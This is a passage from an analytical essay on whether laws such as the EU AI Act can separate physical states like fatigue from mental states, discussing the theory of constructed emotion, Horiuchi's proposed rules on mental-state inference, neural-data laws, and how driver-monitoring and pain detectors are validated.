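The theory of constructed emotion, proposed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, would put tiredness and anger in the same category. It holds that the brain builds emotions partly from signals about the state of the body. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, start from the idea that a brain's main job is to manage the body's energy by anticipating what it will need. The brain receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut but not their causes, so it cannot tell from a pounding heart alone whether the cause is stairs, coffee or a threat.

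To resolve this ambiguity, the brain draws on similar past events to predict what will happen next. These predictions prepare the body to act and give its sensations meaning, and new signals then confirm or correct the predictions. In a book quoted by Nautilus, Barrett writes that "an emotion is your brain's creation of what your bodily sensations mean." The person feels afraid if the brain draws on past instances of fear, but presumably just feels out of breath if it draws on memories of climbing stairs.

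Barrett and Lida compare this to how people classify a dandelion as food in a salad, a weed in a lawn or a flower in a bouquet, depending on what they want from it. Similarly, instances of anger may share a purpose, such as removing an obstacle, while the body does something different each time. They conclude that bodily changes have no built-in emotional meaning, but other emotion researchers dispute this.

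Barrett and Lida describe valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is) as mental features that the brain computes while it interprets signals, and they put fatigue and effort on the same list. An earlier version of the theory held that people start with simple feelings, which vary in valence and arousal, and turn them into emotions by categorising them. That version left room to treat the simple feelings as a bodily layer and the emotion as a mental layer on top, a picture Barrett and Lida now reject. Feldman and colleagues, who take a similar approach, classify pain, hunger and thirst as "somatic" mental states, alongside emotions such as anger and fear.

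If the theory is right, a law that separates feeling tired from feeling angry divides two products of the same process. The theory does allow a boundary between bodily states and feelings. A heartbeat or a hormone level exists however the brain interprets it, so a system that reports only heart rate makes no claim about the mind. Reporting that a person feels tired is the same kind of claim as reporting that they feel afraid, and it would also be hard to check from sensors alone. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that, on Barrett's theory, researchers should give priority to what people say they feel.

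The theory is still disputed, and Barrett and Lida themselves describe emotion science as in a "stalemate". The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who explains emotions as states that rewards and punishments produce, argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that Barrett's emphasis on signals from inside the body conflicts with the evidence. In *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025) propose a compromise in which Barrett's theory explains feelings, while its main rival, which holds that evolution shaped a small set of basic emotions, explains emotions themselves. Barrett's side rejects this division. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* calls it misleading to split emotion into "objective physical states and subjective feelings".

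The case for treating the four states as mental does not depend on this dispute. Even if Barrett is wrong, pain is still an experience and attention is still directed at something. Her theory matters most for the feeling of tiredness, because it gives a reason to think that even this apparently simple feeling involves interpretation.

### What a defender of the physical category can keep

A defender of the AI Act's approach can reply that each of the four states has a bodily component that researchers can define and measure separately: nociception for pain, cortisol release for stress, sleep pressure for fatigue, and gaze for attention. A system could report only that component, without inferring a mental state.

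This reply is correct, but it could also be used to classify emotions as physical states. Fear has bodily components too, including a racing heart, and van Heijst and colleagues would go further and separate the whole emotion from the feeling. If having a measurable bodily component made a state physical, fear would be physical, and the Act's distinction would collapse. The argument that all mental states are ultimately brain states has the same problem. The reply works only for words that people use when they want to know about the bodily component.

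Another reply is that two categories can be distinct even if the border between them is blurred. Nobody can name the exact second at which a dozing driver falls asleep, but some drivers are plainly asleep and others plainly awake. Likewise, a driver's sleep and an employee's contempt can be different kinds of state even though cases such as mental fatigue are hard to classify.

Both replies work best for fatigue. In ordinary use, the word can mean sleep pressure or muscle fatigue, which are clearly bodily conditions and are often what matters in practice. An airline that wants to know whether a pilot might fall asleep has good reason to measure sleep pressure even if the pilot feels fine. The Act's example of pilots and drivers fits this meaning well, but software that tells an office manager whose enthusiasm for a task is fading is a much weaker fit.

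The replies partly work for stress, because a respectable tradition defines it as a bodily response. EBSCO's *Stress* traces this tradition to Walter Cannon, who described the fight-or-flight reaction, and Hans Selye, who thought the body responded in much the same way whatever the source of stress. A factory manager worried about heat could monitor stress in Selye's sense without asking what workers believed. But an employer who wants to know whether staff feel overwhelmed needs to know how they appraise their situation, which cortisol levels do not measure.

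The bodily component of attention, such as gaze, is better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver looking at their lap is almost certainly not watching the road, so a car can give a warning without knowing the driver's thoughts. However, a driver can look at the road without attending to it, as the gorilla experiment suggests. Alertness, meaning a general readiness to respond, is easier to treat as a bodily condition because it is not directed at anything in particular. But it is only part of what people mean by attention, since someone can be fully alert and thinking about the wrong thing.

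The replies are weakest for pain. Nociception is measurable in principle, and an anaesthetist may want to track it in an unconscious patient, but the pain association's definition distinguishes it from pain. Appealing to clear cases does not help either, because a toothache or a burn is among the clearest examples of a felt state. Lawmakers could still defend excluding pain on privacy grounds, since a toothache reveals little about what a patient thinks of other people, but that defence works just as well if pain is mental.

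## The view that the line depends on what is claimed and how it is used

On a third view, the line depends on what people take a system's output to show, rather than on whether the inferred state is physical or mental. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) proposes legal rules based on this view.

### One score from two sources

Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software computes the score either from brain signals recorded by a wearable device or from the applicant's writing and old online posts. Everything else is the same in both cases, including the range of accuracy, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the score.

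The applicant is in the same position in both cases. But a law about brain data covers only one version, so an employer can avoid it by buying the text-based product. The AI Act leaves a similar gap because its biometric requirement excludes the content of written text.

The same score can support several claims, so sorting by kind of state does not settle where the line falls. An employer can read a high eyelid-closure score as a need for sleep, a lapse of attention or a lack of commitment, and can choose among these readings long after the recording was made. An inaccurate score can also do harm. In one study that Horiuchi cites, two language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports. That leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation between people unexplained, but an employer could still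 reject someone because of such an estimate.

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that privacy laws should protect data based on harm and risk instead of classifying it by its nature. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* makes a related distinction for brain recordings, calling them "mental data" only when someone interprets them to infer mental processes, such as an intention.

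### What brings a system under the rules

Horiuchi's rules apply only when three conditions hold together:

1. Software produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, label, ranking or alert, or someone has configured it to do so.
2. Someone presents or treats the representation as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, remembers, intends, decides or controls their actions, or of their psychological disposition.
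3. The representation belongs to an identifiable person, or someone could reasonably link it to one.

A regulator could establish the second condition from a product's design, documents and interface, or from what customers do with it. The technical ability to infer a mental state is not enough, so a fatigue camera whose software could also detect anger would stay outside the rules until someone set it up or used it to detect anger. The rules do not require proof that the score is correct or that it has hurt anyone.

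A physiological variable does not count as a mental characteristic merely because it correlates with one. Heart rate rises with anxiety, but a reading of 110 beats a minute on a watch is not a claim about anxiety, whereas the word "anxious" on its display would be. Without this provision, the rules would cover almost every bodily signal, since most correlate with some mental state.

A matching provision stops companies from avoiding the rules by choosing a neutral name, such as "engagement", "risk" or "propensity". Suppose a school buys software that gives each pupil an engagement score, and the manual says that a low score means the pupil is not paying attention. The score is then a claim about attention, so the rules apply. They would not apply if the score only counted the pages a pupil had opened and the school treated it only as a count. The same test would help with the office wristband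 that reports "physiological strain", a case the Commission's guidelines leave uncertain. The answer would depend on whether the seller or the employer treats the reading as a sign of who is failing to cope.

### Duties before, during and after the inference

Horiuchi attaches duties to how a system obtains its data (elicitation), the score or label it produces (attribution), and what an institution does with the result (use). A chatbot that secretly steered a conversation to draw out signs of a personality trait would break the elicitation rules even if it never stored a score. The person should be able to see and challenge any score, and there are limits on passing it on. Using the score for a decision adds further duties without removing the earlier ones, so an applicant's consent to the use of a score would not excuse an employer who had obtained it covertly.

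The score would have to be kept with a record of how it was produced, including the task, the calibration and whether the person cooperated. Horiuchi calls this record "interactional provenance". It is meant to stop an employer, for example, from assuming that a score calibrated on clinic patients will work on job applicants.

The proposal also separates two ways an inference can do harm. A wrong score can lead to someone losing a job, while an accurate one can expose a secret or reveal a weakness to a manipulator. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from errors but makes the score more useful for manipulation. Horiuchi therefore requires both evidence of validity and limits on intrusion, and meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other.

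How strict the duties are depends on seven yes-or-no questions, which sort permitted practices into three tiers.

| | When it applies | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher condition applies, as with a voluntary mood diary that stays on the user's phone | Explain what the output means and its limits; allow deletion |
| Tier 2 | Invasive sensing, close integration with the body, continuous monitoring, a vulnerable person, or disclosure of a core attribute to others | Test accuracy across groups; get renewable permission; offer a way to pause |
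| Tier 3 | A major decision such as hiring; a person who cannot refuse without substantial loss; or a foreseeable error that is serious and hard to reverse | Validate the system for its actual use; arrange independent review; let people contest the result |

A core attribute is a sensitive characteristic such as mental health, religious or political commitment, or intention.

Horiuchi would forbid two practices that rank above the tiers, unless someone could establish a narrow legal exception. The first is a closed loop without consent, in which a system infers a mental state and acts on it with no independent human decision in between. The action must affect something substantial, such as a patient's brain stimulation or a consequential choice. The second is using an inference about a core attribute for a major decision or for manipulation, when the inference is secret or the person cannot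 realistically refuse it. An example is secretly profiling applicants' religion to exclude them.

Horiuchi places the "emotionally unstable" score in Tier 3 whether it comes from brain signals or from text, because both versions affect a hiring decision. An ordinary headset adds no duty just because it reads brain signals, though an implant would add duties on bodily safety and removal. But Tier 3 applies only if the applicant knows about the score and can decline it without losing a fair chance at the job, which many applicants could not do. The score would probably count as a claim about mental health. If so, an employer who told applicants to accept it or withdraw would face the default prohibition for either version.

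### A fatigue alert for the driver and a score for the manager

Suppose a system in a lorry uses a camera to measure the driver's eyelid closure, sounds a chime when the driver seems likely to fall asleep, and sends nothing to anyone else. Horiuchi does not discuss this case, but the alert would probably fall outside the rules, because falling asleep is a bodily condition and nobody is treating the measurement as evidence of what the driver thinks or feels.

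A change of wording could bring the alert into scope. If the dashboard displayed "You are not paying attention", the alert would be a claim about the driver's attention. Because the camera runs continuously, the system would then belong in Tier 2 at least, even though only the driver sees the message. Tier 2 requires an accessible way to pause, which is awkward for a safety device. Horiuchi does allow exceptions to the consent requirements where a specific law provides for them and nothing less intrusive would work. A legally required drowsiness detector might meet that test.

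If the haulage firm sends the same score to a manager who treats it as evidence of low commitment, the score now stands for a psychological disposition, so the rules apply. The firm is mainly responsible, because its use of the score gave it that new meaning. If the manager relies on the score to discipline or dismiss the driver, the practice is in Tier 3, and the firm has to show that the score is valid for judging commitment. The firm would struggle to show this, because the 1998 laboratory test linked eyelid closure to slow reactions in sleep-deprived men, and a committed driver with a newborn baby might score worse than a bored one who slept well.

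Low commitment to a job is probably not a core attribute, but an intention is. A firm that secretly used the score to identify and dismiss drivers who intended to resign would therefore face the default prohibition. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, an engineering paper on monitoring people who run critical systems, similarly recommends against reusing raw brain recordings for discipline, employability or productivity scoring.

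However, these rules do not help the driver who loses a job over a fatigue log if the manager claims only that the driver was tired, meaning short of sleep, because that is a claim about the body. If "tired" means feeling weary, Horiuchi's list covers it, because the list includes how a person feels. Pain seems to qualify for the same reason. So the proposal does not entirely avoid sorting states into physical and mental. It applies the distinction to what someone claims on a particular occasion, which is easier to settle than what "fatigue" means in general, but the hard cases from medicine and psychology remain.

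### UNESCO's Recommendation and the American neural-data laws

The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025. It covers brain recordings and other data that people can use to infer mental states. A brochure from three of UNESCO's national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples.

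UNESCO's approach is close to Horiuchi's, which draws on it, but UNESCO's test depends on what the data make possible, so it could cover a heart-rate record from which nobody has drawn a mental conclusion. The brochure says that monitoring fatigue and stress could make truck drivers safer, but it also calls on governments to prohibit employers from using such data for purposes that workers have not agreed to. That would help the driver with the fatigue log even if the manager claimed nothing about the driver's mind. The Recommendation is not binding, and it leaves governments to decide who must do what. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests that it could become a starting point for binding laws.

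The laws in California and Colorado instead depend on where the data comes from. California's law protects information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". The brain signals behind the "emotionally unstable" score would count as neural data, but a score based on the applicant's posts would not, although other privacy rules might cover it. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), the medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, says they aim to protect the neural data itself, not to regulate the AI that might use it.

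*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) shows how hard it is to draw this boundary. The peripheral nervous system controls the hands and affects the heart, so a broad definition of neural data could cover typing or a smartwatch. Montana's law avoids this by excluding pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate, but software can estimate emotions from some of the same signals. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Victory doubts that this reaches many consumer products, since companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. Use also matters in California, where the stricter protection applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about someone.

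Delaware, which in September 2026 became the sixth state to legislate on neural data, has moved closer to regulating the conclusions drawn from data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that from January 2027 sensitive data will include inferences that reveal a sensitive category. Companies that supply reports for hiring decisions will also have to require recipients to tell people when a report counts against them and to describe the data behind the decision. A vendor that sold the "emotionally unstable" score to an employer would probably have to comply whatever data the score was based on, unless federal credit-reporting law already governed the report.

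### Objections to the proposal

The rules risk covering ordinary communication, since people constantly guess at one another's moods and much everyday software responds to its users. Horiuchi excludes human interpretation without technical help, next-word prediction that assigns no mental meaning, and personalisation based only on what people choose or do. The rules would not cover a spelling assistant unless it turned a user's history into something like a depression profile. These exclusions work less well for chatbots. A passing estimate that a user is upset can fall under the rules if it guides the next reply, so a chatbot that softens its tone in response could have Tier 1 duties. These duties are light but would apply to a very large number of conversations.

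Regulation might also make weak science look respectable, because an "instability score" with its own legal category sounds like a measurement of something real. Horiuchi replies that regulating a score would not give it any standing as evidence, and that institutions would have to justify the score or disregard it.

Intent can be hard to prove, and a manager can easily deny having read a fatigue score as a sign of laziness. Horiuchi does not treat this as a separate objection, but the proposal partly answers it, because a regulator can look at manuals, dashboards and actual decisions without proving what anyone was thinking. This should work against a company that sells "commitment scores", but it is much weaker against a manager who writes nothing down and can also invoke the exclusion for unaided human interpretation. Horiuchi concedes that organisations may classify their own systems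 strategically.

Defenders of neural-data laws argue that brain sensing deserves its own rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) gives as one reason that people cannot choose which neural information to disclose, and *Mental privacy* adds that the signals reflect subconscious activity. Horiuchi accepts that invasive sensing and closed loops are more dangerous, and adds duties for them on top of the common rules. This answers the argument well for implants. For a simple headset, however, Horiuchi's scheme gives involuntary disclosure no extra weight, even though it distinguishes headset data from an essay that the applicant chose to write and, to a lesser degree, from a face or a voice.

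Horiuchi considers the most serious alternative to be regulating harmful activities directly, without any category of mental inference. A law could forbid covert manipulation, or dismissing workers over scores that nobody has validated for that purpose. Horiuchi agrees that such rules should take priority where lawmakers can define the harmful act, but argues that they come too late for some problems. A score can pass from a clinic to a data broker to an employer before anyone makes a decision with it, and by then nobody may know how the clinic produced it. This is a good reason to regulate the inference as well as the use. But a rule about dismissals would protect the driver with the fatigue log, whom Horiuchi's rules leave out, and courts would not have to decide whether fatigue is a physical or mental state.

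## What driver monitoring systems measure when they report drowsiness or distraction

The AI Act uses a tired pilot or driver as its model example of a physical state, so a separate category of physical states should work in cars if it works anywhere. New cars in the European Union now need both a drowsiness detector and a system that warns of distraction. The distraction system became compulsory in all new cars and light vans on 7 July 2026, according to Clubic's *Sécurité routière : pourquoi votre prochaine voiture neuve surveillera obligatoirement votre regard* (2026), two years after the rule first applied to newly approved models.

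### Steering wheels and cameras

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warning systems to judge alertness from how the vehicle behaves, so a car can comply without a camera. As drivers become drowsy, they make fewer tiny steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in the lane varies more. These patterns are hard to interpret in towns, where drivers turn often, so the system only has to switch on above 70 km/h. It also has to work without biometric information, although manufacturers may add physiological measurements as a secondary input. Steering is fairly indirect evidence about the driver, since a crosswind or a moment of distraction can also make a car wander.

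Distraction is harder to detect that way. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, writes that the new rule makes cabin cameras and sensors a critical requirement. The camera films the driver's face, often in near-infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds points around each eye and divides the eye's height by its width, and the resulting number falls as the lid closes. Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, used such a system in a driving simulator. It smoothed the number over successive frames to remove flicker, then compared it with a threshold that kept adjusting because eye shape and lighting vary. It counted frames below the threshold as closed. The share of closed frames gives PERCLOS, the eyelid measure from the 1998 test, and an unbroken run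 of closed frames gives the length of a single closure.

Software estimates gaze by combining the direction of the face with the position of the eyes within it, and works out which part of the cabin the driver is looking at. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls a glance made by turning the head an "owl" movement and one made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement. A system that loses track of the eyes but still follows the head can detect owl movements but will miss lizard movements, such as those of a driver facing forward while reading a phone in their lap.

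The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a distraction warning system that alerts a driver who looks into a zone well below the windscreen for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. The system may use a camera but must not identify the driver. Its stated purpose is to determine when the driver's "visual attention" has left the driving task, but the required measurement is where the eyes point and for how long.

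### Euro NCAP's stopwatch

Car makers don't have to follow Euro NCAP, but they want its star ratings. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (July 2026 version) goes further than the law and specifies a precise duration for most states.

| State | What counts as the state | How the laboratory checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds | A test driver looks at chosen spots in the car |
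| Short distraction | Glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 | A test driver makes a timed series of glances |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | A test driver shuts their eyes |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | A test driver shuts their eyes |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or gaze still off the road 3 seconds after a distraction warning | A test driver keeps their eyes shut or looks at their lap |
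| Drowsiness | A level above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or an equivalent | Mainly from documents the manufacturer supplies |

Manufacturers may use other methods for some of these states, for example by taking earlier drowsiness into account when detecting sleep.

Euro NCAP's protocol defines sleep as unconsciousness due to fatigue, but its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires an awake test driver to close their eyes for up to seven seconds and wait for the warning. A system therefore passes by reporting sleep in someone who is awake. This hardly matters for safety, because a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in three seconds and a driver with closed eyes can't steer it, awake or not. But the test checks only that the system can time an eye closure, not that it can tell sleep from a long, deliberate blink, so it doesn't justify a log entry reading "driver asleep, 02:14".

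### The scale behind the word "drowsy"

Euro NCAP defines every state in the table by the driver's eyes except drowsiness, for which it uses the nine-point scale on which drivers in the *UL-DD* recordings rated themselves. EU law uses the same scale. Level 7 is "sleepy, no effort to keep awake", level 8 is "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and level 9 adds "fighting sleep". The law permits a warning at level 7 and requires one by level 8, where the driver starts making an effort to stay awake. The driver is best placed to report that effort, which suggests that drowsiness, as defined here, is not a purely physical state.

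Before selling a car, the manufacturer has to test the drowsiness system on at least ten people, either in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup. The drivers rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. If a rating climbs to 8 or 9 without a warning, that counts as a miss unless the next rating falls back. If the next rating is below 7, the manufacturer has to exclude that run because the ratings are probably unreliable. The test doesn't require anyone to check the driver's eyelids or reactions to find out which rating was wrong.

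The system passes if average sensitivity exceeds 40 percent, or 35 percent for tests on an open road. An alternative criterion sets a statistical lower limit of 20 percent, to make it likely that the system works for nearly all drivers. If ten drivers in a simulator each become drowsy once, a system that warns five of them passes. The European Commission attributes the low threshold to the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and the indirect nature of the measurement.

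The regulation defines a false alarm and requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but it sets no minimum specificity and no limit on the number of false alarms. Each participant must contribute at least one correct warning or one miss, so drivers who never become sleepy cannot count towards the result. A device that chimed every five minutes would score perfectly on sensitivity, though an approval authority would presumably object to it.

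Instead of self-reports, manufacturers can use PERCLOS, video ratings from at least three sleep experts, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They must then show that their threshold is equivalent to level 8 on the Karolinska scale, so these measures are still judged against self-ratings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* records that in 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a drowsiness regulation based on the EU one, by 35 votes to none. By contrast, some Chinese standards use blinking and yawning, according to Wang and colleagues, and Japan's guidelines include criteria for judging drowsiness from facial expressions, according to *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*.

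A defender of the EU test could argue that the rating is just a convenient way to measure the body's state, much as a doctor asks whether a patient feels feverish before taking their temperature. The scale's history supports this. In *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, its developer recalls wanting a simple subjective measure with a direct link to objective sleepiness. Early laboratory work connected lapses on an attention test to slow rolling eye movements and changes in brain rhythms, and a follow-up experiment recorded brain activity while people used a prototype of the scale. The argument depends on how closely the ratings match the body's state in practice.

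### How far the measures agree

Karolinska sleepiness ratings agree moderately with measures such as reaction times, lapses and brain rhythms, and some of the best figures overstate the agreement. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* reports a correlation of 0.56, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. That figure comes from 16 women who rated themselves eight times a day for three days.

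*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* found a much higher correlation, 0.94, between air traffic controllers' self-rated fatigue and PERCLOS. But the researchers had first removed every sample with the middle rating on a seven-point scale, and removing ambiguous cases tends to strengthen a correlation. Of the remaining samples, 2,655 were in the alert group and only 157 in the fatigued one. A driver monitoring system has to assess the ambiguous cases too, and a warning is probably most useful while the driver is still moderately drowsy.

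Eyelid measures perform worst in that middle range. Abe (2023) found in a review, *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, that PERCLOS does not clearly outperform other measures in driving, although it does in button-press tests. In one simulator study, losing two to four hours of sleep did not change PERCLOS. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate it. They use different thresholds for a closed eye, and some include fast blinks. Different devices can also give different values for the same person at the same time.

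In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, drivers of all ages rated themselves much sleepier after a night without sleep, but PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure, rose significantly only in the younger ones. Abe notes that the older drivers also drifted more in their lane, so their self-ratings reflected a real change that PERCLOS did not detect. Abe suggests that inattention, rather than falling asleep, may have impaired the older drivers.

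Aksoy and colleagues had 51 professional male drivers, all referred for suspected breathing problems during sleep, drive on a simulated motorway for 50 minutes. Drivers whom the camera system classed as drowsy for longer tended to have more accidents (a correlation of 0.46), while scores on a questionnaire, the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, were unrelated to accidents (−0.02). The researchers point out that drivers may understate their sleepiness for fear of losing a licence. But the comparison unfairly favours the camera system in two ways. The questionnaire covers how readily someone has dozed off in recent weeks, not how sleepy they are at the wheel. And the study counted an accident only if it happened during an eye-closure episode or within 30 seconds afterwards, so drivers with more closures had more chances for an accident to count.

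People can also fall asleep without feeling sleepy beforehand. *Exploring SLEEPINESS through home monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG* calls feeling sleepy and falling asleep "not interchangeable" and mentions people with Parkinson's disease to whom this happens suddenly. A warning based on feeling sleepy would come too late for them.

An independent measure of drowsiness would help, but developers often use one measure as the ground truth for another. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features* labelled brain recordings by eyelid closure. For an earlier detector based on heart rhythms, *Detection of Driver Drowsiness Using Wavelet Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* took labels from PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure, but the researchers had set the PERCLOS threshold using people's Karolinska ratings of their own sleepiness. The detector's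 definition of drowsiness therefore came from self-report, even though its input was heart rhythm. To avoid this, *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) trains steering-based models on labels from EEG, which it describes as a direct physiological measure of fatigue. Those labels are free of self-report provided that nobody used ratings to decide which brain rhythms count as drowsy.

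Bodaghi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, for their drivers' repeated ratings, but consistent ratings can still all be too low.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A gaze timer can detect when a driver looks away from the road, but not when a driver watching the road is thinking about something else. Suppose a driver on a motorway glances at the touchscreen five times in 30 seconds, for two seconds each time, looking back at the road in between. No single glance counts as a long distraction, but together they reach Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds, so the car can issue a warning. The EU's minimum rule probably wouldn't trigger one, because it times single looks. Another driver stares straight ahead for the whole 30 seconds while rehearsing an argument. This driver doesn't reach any of the gaze thresholds, but may well be slower to react if the car in front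 brakes.

Researchers call the second case cognitive distraction. *EyeCue* (2026) distinguishes it from taking hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, and describes it as "latent and non-observable". However, *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) reports that earlier research has linked it to a narrower gaze, in which drivers keep their eyes near the centre of the road, move them less from side to side and up and down, and check the mirrors and speedometer less often. The study examines measures of this narrowing in different traffic conditions and with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead.

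A driver preoccupied with an argument may look at the road more than an attentive driver who keeps checking the mirrors, and so score better on a simple count of time with eyes on the road. A narrowed gaze is also ambiguous, since there may be little else to look at on an empty, straight road.

To reduce that ambiguity, *EyeCue* combines gaze with video from the driver's point of view, on the grounds that eye tracking alone lacks information about the scene. Software can then relate where the driver is looking to what is happening there. A fixed stare means little when the road is clear, but more when a cyclist is pulling out on the right. *EyeCue* also cites a shortage of large, general data sets as an obstacle. Labeling must be part of the difficulty. A researcher can film a driver looking at a phone, but to label a driver as lost in thought, the researcher has to either ask the driver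 or set a mental task and assume that it worked.

The EU lets manufacturers add warnings based on signs of cognitive distraction but does not require them. In 2022, Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030* placed both cognitive distraction and stress detection "in the long term" and described effective systems for cognitive distraction as still a hope for the future. The July 2026 protocol gives no points for either. *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025) includes sensing impaired driving in its outline of work on the 2029 revision, but not cognitive distraction or stress.

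Driver monitoring systems may soon make a less obvious inference about the mind, which is what the driver intends. VBOX Automotive's *Why Euro NCAP is shifting the rules of ADAS testing*, a commercial page, predicts that the 2029 rules will encourage systems that use gaze, head position and engagement to tell an accidental lane departure from a deliberate one. The purpose is harmless, since drivers switch off systems that resist their steering. But a car that doesn't intervene because it has classified a manoeuvre as deliberate is estimating an intention, and the AI Act lists intentions alongside emotions.

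### What the evidence gives each view

The view that physical states form a separate category is strongest for sleep and severe drowsiness. Abe reports that PERCLOS also tracks failing vigilance in tests that use sounds, which closed eyelids do not block. Drooping lids therefore indicate a change in the brain as well as obstructing sight. Drivers who nod off without feeling sleepy are even better evidence, because they show that the dangerous condition can occur without the feeling. Someone who holds this view can argue that the Karolinska scale is a poor instrument and the industry should replace it.

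The scale remains the reference for now, though, and this supports the view that fatigue is already a mental state, because the law requires a warning no later than the point where drivers report "some effort to keep awake". Abe's definition of drowsiness also mixes the physiological and the mental, since it includes changes in mood, motivation and the experience of sleepiness alongside changes in the nervous system. The case is stronger for attention, because engineers who try to detect a driver rehearsing an argument are trying to detect a thought, whereas cars can time glances without any theory of the mind.

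On the view that the line between physiological and mental state inference depends on the claim, the gaze and eyelid rules work as well as they do because they time what the eyes do. Calling the driver "asleep" or "distracted" is a further inference. The difference hardly matters for a chime inside the car, but it matters once someone stores the word without the measurement. This view helps less with drowsiness, because there is no agreed bodily measurement to check the word against when someone challenges it.

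### Testing for impairment alone

Drowsiness labels can come from drivers' behavior instead of self-report. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses recordings from a monotonous 90-minute driving task in which the car drifted out of its lane at random moments, and bases its labels on how quickly the driver responded. If a driver's normal reaction time is 0.8 seconds, reactions under 1.2 seconds count as alert and reactions over 2 seconds as drowsy, provided that a broader measure of the driver's reaction time falls in the same range. Reactions between 1.2 and 2 seconds get neither label. The model then predicts the label from three seconds of brain activity recorded before the drift.

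*Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness* (2008) compared a bodily score of sleepiness with driving performance. Researchers scored how much of each period contained slow eye movements and brain rhythms typical of sleepiness, and the risk of leaving the lane rose once that share reached 30 percent. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only 19 drivers, but this kind of threshold doesn't require anyone to rate how sleepy the driver is.

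A detector trained only on performance labels could still respond to how sleepy drivers feel, because tired people usually feel tired and a model could pick up signs of either. A convincing test would need some drivers who feel sleepy but react quickly, perhaps because they are bored, and others who feel fine but react slowly, as may happen after coffee or in sleep disorders that strike without warning. Researchers would collect self-ratings of sleepiness but keep them out of the training data. They would then check whether the detector's score rose with missed signals and lane departures among drivers who gave the same rating, and whether it rose with the rating among drivers who performed equally well. A detector of impairment should show the first effect but not the second. The test would also have to include rested drivers, so that false alarms counted against the system, and older drivers,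 whose eyelids may not show that they are drowsy.

Even a detector that passed the test would not justify the word "drowsy", because the lane-drift labels measure slow reactions, and a rested driver who is lost in thought may also react slowly. A "slow to react" warning would be correct in both cases and would not require inferring whether the driver was sleepy or distracted.

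## How pain and stress detectors compare with what people report

Researchers can check a drowsiness detector against missed signals and lane departures, without asking drivers how sleepy they feel. Pain has no comparable test, since someone with a bad back may work normally all day, so researchers usually check a pain detector by asking people about their pain. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) describes self-report as the gold standard for assessing pain. But many of the people who most need a pain detector, such as those with severe dementia, cannot answer reliably. People who wear stress-tracking watches usually can, so researchers have compared the watches' scores with what the wearers say they feel.

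### Scoring pain from the face

Many facial pain detectors start from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that breaks expressions down into numbered muscle movements called action units (AUs). Trained coders or software rate the strength of each movement. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, give the formula for a widely used score, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index:

Score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

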